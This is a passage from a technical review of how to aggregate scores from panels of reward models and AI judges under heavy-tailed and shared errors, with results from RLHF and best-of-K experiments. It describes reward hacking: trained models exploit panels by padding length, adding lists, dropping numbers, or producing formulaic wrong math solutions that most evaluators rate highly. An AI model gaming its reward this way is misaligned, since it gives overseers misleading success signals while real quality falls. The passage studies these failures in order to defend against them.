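Eisenstein and colleagues argue that an aggregator should return a lower score when the models disagree. Besides the minimum, which they found inferior overall, they tried the mean minus the standard deviation of the scores. More generally, the rule is

mean − lambda · standard deviation,

where lambda sets the size of the penalty.

To see how it handles a heavy tail, suppose one of n proxies overrates a candidate by a huge amount X and the other errors are small. The mean rises by X/n. The standard deviation, calculated with the usual divisor of n − 1, is about X/√n. The score therefore changes by

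X · (1/n − lambda/√n).

This is negative if lambda is above 1/√n, which is one third for nine proxies. In that case, a single huge overestimate can't determine the search result. With lambda at 1, the score becomes very high only if at least five of the nine errors are huge and similar in size, so the upper tail index is 7.5, the same as the median's.

But the penalty means that a single overestimate can hurt a good candidate. In the first table of five proxies, candidate B has scores of 8, 7, 2, 8 and 6, and its mean minus standard deviation is 3.7. If proxy 5 gave it 60 instead of 6, the result would drop to −7.2, although the minimum would still be 2. A huge error in either direction can therefore eliminate a candidate, and the lower tail index stays at alpha.

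A sample's standard deviation is always finite, but if the variance is infinite, its typical size grows with the number of proxies n, as n^(1/alpha − 1/2). With alpha at 1.5, going from nine proxies to 9,000 roughly triples the penalty, which still depends heavily on each candidate's largest error. As n goes to infinity, the penalty becomes infinite for every candidate, so it can't rank them.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of the mean's error when tails are light. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. The spread of the scores depends only on the specific parts, which averaging reduces. With nine judges and no shared error, the expected squared spread is 8/9 of one judge's error variance, but the mean's error variance is only 1/9 of one judge's. The penalty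 therefore mostly reflects errors that averaging has already cancelled, and it misses shared errors.

Some methods instead subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a rule among its comparisons, with five reward models and a multiple of 0.5. If one model overrates a candidate by 60 and the other four are exactly right, the mean rises by 12, but the rule subtracts 288. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, the lower tail index falls to alpha/2. In the standing example that is 0.75, so the average of this score over a policy's outputs doesn't exist.

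### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. They treat the reward r for an output as uncertain, with a distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution, but pays beta times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice multiplies p by e^(−r/beta), which favours low rewards, and the resulting cautious reward is

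−beta · log E[e^(−r/beta)].

For a panel, E is the average over the n scores. As beta grows, the adversary has to stay close to p and the formula approaches the mean. As beta shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian, the formula equals the mean minus (variance / (2 · beta)).

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it a score of 8 and the two give it a 1, the mean is 6.6 and the median is 8.

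| beta | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2 · beta) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −2.1 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | falls without limit |

Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance rule can give a value below the lowest score, although no weighted average of the panel's scores can be that low. They still recommend it as the default for small panels, because a few scores are too few to estimate skewness and the other finer features of the distribution that the exact formula reflects. They also note that one very low score can dominate the exact formula when beta is small.

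The exact formula doesn't remove a heavy lower tail either. Its result is always between the minimum and the minimum plus beta · log n. With nine proxies and beta at 1, the result is at most 2.2 points above the minimum, so a huge underestimate by one proxy lowers it almost as much as it lowers the minimum. If p itself has a power-law lower tail, E[e^(−r/beta)] is infinite and the cautious reward is minus infinity for every beta.

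For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on quantiles, such as CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages the scores below a chosen quantile and is finite whenever the mean exists. With a small panel, this helps only partly. In the standing example, averaging the three lowest of nine scores makes large underestimates about a fifth as likely as under the minimum, but the lower tail index remains 1.5 because the average still includes the lowest score.

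### The second-lowest score and other low quantiles

A low quantile that uses one ranked score ignores the scores below it. By the earlier rule for ranked scores, the r-th lowest of n has a lower tail index of r · alpha and an upper tail index of (n + 1 − r) · alpha. For nine proxies in the standing example, the results at K = 10,000 are:

| Score used | Upper tail index | Lower tail index | Typical largest error | Candidates losing more than 10 points | Winner's average true value |
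|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% | 2.0 |
| Second-lowest | 12 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Third-lowest | 10.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.03% | 3.1 |
| Median | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.00001% | 2.5 |

Using the second-lowest score instead of the lowest removes most of the large underestimates and gives up little protection against overestimates. The third-lowest score gives the best winners of the four. It is more resistant than the median to the overestimates that a search selects, and a candidate can win without nearly all the proxies overestimating it.

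The same holds for gross underestimates. If each proxy has a 10 per cent chance of grossly underestimating a candidate, the minimum avoids a gross underestimate for 39 per cent of candidates, the second-lowest score for 77 per cent and the third-lowest for 95 per cent. The drawback is that a warning from only one proxy no longer counts.

The tails of low quantiles also get lighter as the panel grows. With 90 proxies, the ninth-lowest score has a lower tail index of 13.5 and an upper tail index of 123, while the minimum's lower tail index is still 1.5. Small panels have fewer low quantiles to choose from. With three proxies, the second-lowest score is the median, and with five, it is the only score between the minimum and the median.

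## What if the proxies share their extreme errors?

Robust aggregators limit the effect of an extreme error by relying on the other proxies, so they fail when those proxies make the same error. If nine proxies all overrate a mediocre candidate by 300 points, their scores are identical to nine correct scores for a candidate who is 300 points better.

### One error common to all the proxies

Suppose the error of proxy j is

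X_j = C + E_j,

where C is an error that every proxy makes on the candidate and E_j belongs to proxy j alone. C might come from a flaw in training data that all the proxies learned from. Because all five aggregators are translation equivariant,

aggregate(X_1, ..., X_n) = C + aggregate(E_1, ..., E_n).

No aggregator in the family reduces C. If C has the distribution of the standing example and each E_j is standard normal, the typical largest error over 10,000 candidates is about 290 under every aggregator, whether we use one proxy or a million. Clipping the scores at a fixed ceiling limits C, but we still can't tell which candidates are good. With a ceiling 10 points above the average true value, about 160 of the 10,000 candidates would reach it through error alone.

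A rare flaw shared by all the proxies can determine which candidate a large search selects. Suppose the nine proxies have the independent errors of the standing example, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a flaw that adds the same power-law error to all nine scores. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest shared error is typically 2.9, while the largest error in the median from independent errors is typically 4.0. Among a million candidates, these figures are 63 and 7.5. Testing the panel on a few thousand candidates would hardly reveal the flaw.

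### A common scale

Errors can be uncorrelated and still become extreme together. Suppose

X_j = S · Z_j,

where the Z_j are independent standard normal errors, and S is a positive scale that varies between candidates but is the same for all the proxies. S might be large for a candidate unlike anything in the training data, where every proxy is close to guessing. If proxy 1 makes a huge error on a candidate, proxy 2 is more likely to make one too, but it is as likely to underrate the candidate as to overrate it. The average of X_1 · X_2 is therefore zero, and so is the correlation if the variance is finite.

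Multiplying every error by a positive number multiplies all five aggregates by that number, so the aggregate error is S · aggregate(Z_1, ..., Z_n). Aggregation shrinks the second factor and leaves S as it was. A result called Breiman's lemma, which appears in *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017), gives the tail of the product. If S has a power-law tail with index alpha, and A is independent of S with a finite moment of order alpha, then for large x

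P(S · A > x) ≈ E[A_+^alpha] · P(S > x),

where A_+ equals A when A is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why, fix A at a positive value a. The product exceeds x when S exceeds x/a, which has probability c · (x/a)^(−alpha), or a^alpha · P(S > x). Averaging over the possible values of a gives the formula. With A as the aggregate of the Z_j, every aggregator has the tail index of S, and the choice of aggregator changes only the constant in front.

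The table shows typical largest errors for nine proxies. For the common scale, alpha is 1.5 and S is set so that a single proxy has the same upper tail as in the standing example.

| | Independent errors, K = 10,000 | Common scale, K = 10,000 | Common scale, K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 292 | 292 | 6,300 |
| Mean | 141 | 97 | 2,100 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 7 | 100 | 2,200 |
| Median-of-means, three groups | 14 | 113 | 2,400 |
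| Median | 4.0 | 119 | 2,600 |
| Minimum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 26 |

The mean now does better than the median, because for any given S the nine errors are Gaussian. With standard normal true values and K = 10,000, the candidate with the highest median has an average true value of about 0.02, compared with 2.5 when errors are independent. The minimum seems unaffected at that K, since its error is still positive for only one candidate in 512. But its largest error grows as fast as the other aggregators', and at a million candidates it is 26, compared with 1.8 when errors are independent.

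The multivariate Student t distribution has this form. Its scale is S = 1/√(W/nu), where W is the sum of nu squared standard normal draws and nu is the number of degrees of freedom. When W is close to zero, S is huge, which gives S a tail index of nu. Each error on its own has an ordinary Student t distribution. With 3 degrees of freedom, the median of nine such proxies has a typical largest error of about 9 over 10,000 candidates and 42 over a million. If the nine errors are independent, the figures are 2.1 and 3.2. In both cases, the individual proxies are equally good and their errors are uncorrelated.

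A large common scale S can be detected from the scores, because it spreads a candidate's scores widely. Discarding every candidate whose scores have a standard deviation above a fixed limit raises the tail index of the mean from alpha to alpha + n − 1, which is 9.5 for the nine proxies in the table. A huge error can then survive only if all nine errors happen to fall close together despite their large scale. The rule does not help against a common error C, which is the same for every proxy.

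### Tail dependence and correlation

The tail dependence coefficient measures how often two errors are extreme together. It is the fraction of candidates in the top share q of proxy 1's errors that are also in the top share q of proxy 2's errors, in the limit as q shrinks to zero. The coefficient is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors of the form C + E_j if the shared term C has a power-law tail and the E_j have light ones. If C and the E_j have equally heavy tails, it is 1/2, because half of each proxy's huge errors come from C.

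Correlation is an average over all candidates, most of which have ordinary errors, so it can be a poor guide to extremes. For two Student t errors with nu degrees of freedom and correlation rho, *Investigating Extreme Dependences* gives the coefficient as

2 · P(T > √((nu + 1) · (1 − rho)/(1 + rho))),

where T has a Student t distribution with nu + 1 degrees of freedom. Two Gaussian errors have a coefficient of 0 at every correlation below 1.

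| Correlation | Gaussian | Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Rank correlations don't solve the problem. *Selected Methods for non-Gaussian Data Analysis* (2018) gives a Student t example in which the ordinary correlation and two rank correlations are all zero but the tail dependence is not.

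The coefficient is also hard to estimate. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns that at moderate correlations, Student t dependence with many degrees of freedom may be hard to distinguish from Gaussian dependence. There are also few extreme errors from which to estimate the coefficient. Among 10,000 candidates, only ten are in the top 0.1 per cent of proxy 1's errors, and with a coefficient of 0.12, about one of those ten would also be in the top 0.1 per cent of proxy 2's. Even a perfect estimate would describe only pairs of proxies, whereas the median of nine proxies fails when five have extreme errors together.

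### Errors shared by part of the panel

Often only some of the proxies share an error, for example because they started from the same pretrained model. Suppose g of the nine proxies make the same error on each candidate, the others err independently, and every proxy's error has tail index alpha. The tail index of the aggregate error is then alpha times the smallest number of independent events that can cause a huge aggregate error.

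The median of nine proxies becomes huge only when at least five of their errors are huge. If g proxies share their extreme errors, one event can produce g huge errors, and the other 5 − g must come from separate events. That makes 6 − g events in all, or one event if g is 5 or more. With g = 4, two events are enough, so the median's tail index is 2 · alpha instead of 5 · alpha. Two huge errors are enough to make the trimmed mean with k = 1 huge, so its index falls to alpha as soon as two proxies share an error. The minimum becomes huge only when all nine errors are huge, which takes 10 − g events, so it keeps some protection until all nine proxies share the error.

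The typical largest errors for the standing example at K = 10,000 are:

| Proxies that share the error | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all independent) | 141 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 149 | 42 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 163 | 84 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 180 | 125 | 23 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 199 | 167 | 292 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 268 | 292 | 292 | 14 |
| 9 | 292 | 292 | 292 | 292 |

Once five proxies share an error, the mean does better than the median, because the other four proxies dilute the shared error.

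If we know which proxies are related, the median-of-means has an advantage over the trimmed mean. If we put three related proxies in one group of three, their shared error spoils only one group average, and a second, independent error must spoil another before the median is badly wrong. The index stays at 2 · alpha, and the typical largest error is about 16, compared with 84 for the trimmed mean. A random split would usually spread the three proxies across groups and lose this protection.

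### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Language models agree on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent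 of the time on average. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Models that choose the same wrong option resemble proxies with a common error C. If the models failed on the same questions but gave different wrong answers, they would be more like proxies with a common scale.

Errors in numerical scores are correlated too. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the models' differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

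Models acting as judges share errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the truth. Errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

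n / (1 + (n − 1) · rho),

which gives 2.2 for nine judges and can't exceed 1/rho, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time instead of about 0.02 per cent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. The reliable ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

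These figures don't carry over directly to best-of-K selection. If the judges misjudge every answer to a hard question by the same amount, the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt are more relevant, because an error there means the judge got the order wrong. Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 on 1,000 such comparisons.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better reply 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21, but those judges were much less accurate.

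Using models from different developers did not prevent correlated errors in either study. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Grouping proxies by developer may therefore miss the real clusters. Mixing strong and weak judges did more to increase independence. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was correct 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three-model panel's 93.3 per cent.

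These results all concern bounded errors, and most concern votes that are either right or wrong. They make independence implausible, but they don't measure the tail dependence of reward-model scores.

### Joint failures that pairwise correlations miss

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent. All three could still be wrong together in a quarter of cases, if the number of wrong judges is always odd, or never, if it is always even.

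Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and they all failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 per cent. A model with Gaussian dependence, fitted to every pairwise correlation, predicted 2.3 per cent. Switching to a model that, unlike the Gaussian, has tail dependence raised the prediction only to 2.6 per cent. Chen attributes the excess to a common-mode event, in which every model fails on the same questions. With only 17 such failures, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. The format of the questions also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when given options, but all the models failed on 10 of the questions when they had to write their own answers.

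*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that the failures of paired AI agents on the same missions were strongly associated. This association was weakest when the agents used models from different vendors, but even then the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher when the other failed.

Hossain and colleagues found that when a smaller group of judges shares an error, the average correlation across the panel can fall while majority votes become less reliable. The same situation arises when g of the nine proxies share an error, and the average correlation can't reveal it. They propose ranking decisions by how many judges outside the group that shares the error support them, which requires knowing who is in that group. When most judges share the error, a rule that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors works better. No fixed rule they tested was best in both situations,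 so they suggest choosing one using a small set of examples with trusted answers. On eight sets of factual claims, this procedure chose the plain majority vote every time.

### Why the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement between judges reflects only their individual errors, so it can't reveal an error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove in an August 2026 preprint that no other statistic of the scores can reveal one either without further assumptions. If nine judges all give a candidate an 8, its true value may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of +5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart.

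Separating the judges' shared error from true quality requires an outside measurement of quality, called an anchor, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer or a reward model outside the panel. If a noisy anchor underrates a candidate by 2 points, every judge appears to overrate that candidate by 2, which looks exactly like a shared error. The apparent variance of the shared error is therefore too high by the variance of the anchor's noise.

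Two anchors with independent errors solve this in principle. The method is to subtract each anchor from the panel's scores and calculate the covariance between the two sets of differences. The anchors' noise drops out of the covariance because it is independent between the two sets. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.63 as the anchor became noisier, while the estimate from two stayed at about 0.62.

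Real anchors may not be good enough for the two-anchor correction. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so Afrin and Shihab tested the correction only in simulation.

### Audits with real reward models

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab used panels of one to four reward models to choose among 32 answers per prompt, with a separate reward model as the anchor. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, although noise in the anchor may exaggerate how much error the four shared.

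| Writer of the answers | Judges | Overrating of the chosen answer | Shortfall from the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The larger panel reduced the overrating by a third to nearly a half, but the chosen answers improved much less. The panels also differed in which judges they included, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of panel size.

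A second audit, on mathematics problems with known answers, avoided this by averaging over every possible panel drawn from five judges. At K = 32, all five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting judges by their error covariances all failed to beat the plain mean reliably. The test could have missed a real difference, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems and 41 per cent of prompts had any correct answer to find.

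Their main guarantees for best-of-K selection also assume light tails. If the mean error is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v, and any bias is the same for every candidate, the winner is overrated on average by that bias plus at most √(2 · v · log K). Afrin and Shihab warn that using an estimated variance for v can be "severely optimistic" when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a shared Student t error with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, so the formula gives 7.4 for 10,000 candidates and 9.1 for a million, while the largest errors are typically 22 and 103.

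For scores with a known range, they also derive a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the tails. They tried it on 855 combinations of panel, aggregator and K, estimating the variance each time from 80 pairs of answers. In every case the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

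## What have experiments on reward models and AI judges found?

Most experiments compare only the mean, the minimum and the mean with a penalty for disagreement, and a few add the median. Combining several proxies usually works better than using one. The choice of aggregator has often mattered less than how much the proxies differ, but there are exceptions in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing among up to 64 answers

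Eisenstein and colleagues ran an early comparison that included the median. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, and a fine-tuning ensemble combines five from the same run.

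The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences were larger with best-of-K selection. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for an average summary. Models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. So a fine-tuning ensemble can detect only about half of the overrating that a pretraining ensemble can.

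An even larger T5 reward model evaluated the results. For pretraining ensembles, the table shows the percentage of prompts on which this larger model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the unoptimized model.

| Task and size of reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (K = 64), 220 million | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
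| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Helpful replies (K = 32), 220 million | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| Helpful replies, 770 million | 79.2 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 |

The mean had the highest win rate in every row but one. The minimum did slightly better with the smallest models on Reddit summaries, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores may vary more there. They list the win rates without margins of error, so gaps of about a point could be due to chance.

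For Reddit summaries, the type of ensemble mattered more than the aggregator. With the largest models, the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble reached 87.3 per cent, lower than even the minimum of a pretraining ensemble. For helpful replies, however, the minimum of a pretraining ensemble never beat the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble.

The judge was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test of the largest models using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as the judge. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles did significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on summaries but not on replies.

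In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics audit, no other rule reliably beat the plain mean, but the audit had only 120 test problems. At K = 32, the mean of five judges chose a correct answer on 12 problems, and the best of the other rules did so on 13.

The minimum can do worse than a single model even without a search for high-scoring answers. Sun and colleagues tested five reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on the fixed pairs of answers in RewardBench. The mean ranked 84.8 per cent of the pairs correctly, the mean minus half the variance 84.0 per cent, a single model 82.9 per cent and the minimum 82.4 per cent. Even light-tailed errors put the minimum at a disadvantage to the mean here, because the minimum of five independent Gaussian errors has 2.2 times the variance of their mean.

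### Choosing among 12,500 answers

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger search. It follows a design by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stands in for the true value. The gold model labelled the pairs of answers used to train five small proxy reward models, and it also scored the final results. The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, so they differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, 25 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

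Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With proxies of 44 million parameters and correct labels, all three kept improving up to K = 12,500. With some wrong labels mixed in, the gold score of the mean's choices peaked and then declined, while the other two showed no decline. All three ended well above the average single model, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with some wrong labels.

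The decline under the mean made little difference at this K. The mean's choices won 57.8 per cent of comparisons against the choices of single models, while the minimum's won 58.3 per cent and the variance rule's won 58.2 per cent. Each figure varied by about a point depending on which single model was used for comparison. The variance rule led the mean by 3.6 points with proxies of 7 million parameters and by 1.5 points with proxies of 1.3 billion.

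Single models trained on the same data also behaved differently under search. The proxy with the highest test error did not overoptimize, while others with lower error did. Some of the harmful errors therefore depended on the random seed, and an ensemble can reduce such errors. But this experiment is a poor model of the case where only one proxy has a heavy-tailed error, because all five proxies learned from the same wrong labels.

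The design also leaves out the errors that proxies would share if they learned from biased human labels, because the gold model both provides the labels and scores the results. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion about whether ensembles can eliminate reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model far more than best-of-K selection does, so it is a harder test of an aggregator. Both groups used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a KL penalty. The next table covers Eisenstein and colleagues' runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, and gives the larger T5 model's scores for the outputs. They did not report reinforcement learning results for the minimum.

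| Task and ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, pretraining | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| Reddit summaries, fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 1.73 |
| Helpful replies, pretraining | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.61 | 2.25 |
| Helpful replies, fine-tuning | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.25 |

The median did better than the mean in only one of the four rows, and by a small amount. Every ensemble did much better than a single model.

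The smallest reward models show what happens as the penalty weakens. These are the scores for helpful replies with pretraining ensembles:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.03 |
| 0.025 | 1.22 | 0.64 | 1.17 | −0.35 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 harmed training with a single model, while results with all three ensemble rules still improved. At 0.025, results with the ensembles declined too. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking in these reinforcement-learning experiments than the T5 judge did, which suggests that the T5 judge missed some shared errors.

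Taking the median of an ensemble can do worse than using a single model. For Reddit summaries with the smallest models and the weakest penalty, the median of a fine-tuning ensemble led to a score of −1.94, compared with −1.78 for a single model and −1.31 for the mean. This may be because most of the five members shared an error, which taking the mean reduces but taking the median does not.

Coste and colleagues found larger differences between aggregators, with the cautious rules doing better than the mean. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, models trained against the mean won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with models trained against single proxies. The win rate was 57.9 per cent for the minimum and 59.0 per cent for the variance rule, each with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. With the largest proxies, it was 63.1 per cent for the variance rule and 56.2 per cent for the mean.

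They also measured how far the proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold in training against the mean, but by only about 20 per cent under the variance rule. Training against the mean therefore moved the model towards answers that some proxies rated much higher than others did. One would expect this from a model exploiting the mean, but it can happen with light tails as well as heavy ones.

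Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it under either rule, with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

A later comparison ranked the aggregators in the opposite order. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained models against ensembles of four reward models based on TinyLlama, and against their own reward model, which merges several specialized parts into one network. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, compared the trained models' answers.

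| Opponent of the merged model | Merged model wins | Ties | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum of four | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The mean came closest to the merged model and the minimum did worst, although Fu and Xue did not compare the ensembles with each other. Their reward models learned from human preferences without deliberately wrong labels, and a language model, rather than the model that supplied the labels, judged the answers. Any of these differences might explain why the order changed.

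*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses the same three rules as baselines, with five reward models. Unlike the median, all three are limits or approximations of the cautious reward that Hahami and colleagues derive. Most later comparisons leave the median out.

### Errors that the whole panel rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for reward hacks that an ensemble does not prevent. They trained models against the mean of a pretraining ensemble and against each of its members, and compared the outputs with the human preference data.

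- In helpful replies, the share containing a list rose to about 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8 per cent, for preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Human annotators had only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying.
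- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, under the ensemble and every member. A summary that leaves out a number can't get that number wrong.

When three of five reward models overrate lists, the median overrates them too, though the minimum might not. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models agree because training moves the language model's outputs far from the reward models' training data, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

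Panels of AI judges can fail in the same way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training with known answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30 per cent to over 90 per cent.

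When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated their final answer, and described it as the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

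A heavy upper tail can't explain this collapse, because a log-probability can't be above 0 and so one evaluator can't lift the average with an enormous score. But log-probabilities have no lower limit, so one confident "No" can outweigh several confident "Yes" answers. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution and the fourth gives it 0.0001. The average log-probability is −2.3, the same as if all four had given 0.10. A second solution that all four rate at 0.5 scores −0.69 and ranks higher, although averaging the plain probabilities would favour the first by 0.74 to 0.50.

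Averaging log-probabilities is therefore already a cautious rule that leans towards the minimum. The lower tail of the log-probabilities is long but not necessarily heavy. If the chance that an evaluator's probability falls below u shrinks like u^a, the chance that its log-probability falls below −x shrinks exponentially, like e^(−ax).

Very low rewards can still distort training, because the method credits each solution with the difference between its reward and the average reward for the same problem. If seven solutions score 0 and an eighth scores −16, the average is −2. Each of the seven then gets a credit of +2, even if some of them are wrong.

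Providing a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator was given the correct answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that detecting a shared error requires information from outside the panel.

### Weighting judges and dropping disputed answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges that graded medical and scientific answers against detailed rubrics during training. The choice of judge alone substantially affected the trained model. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, though someone choosing a judge in advance may not know which is best.

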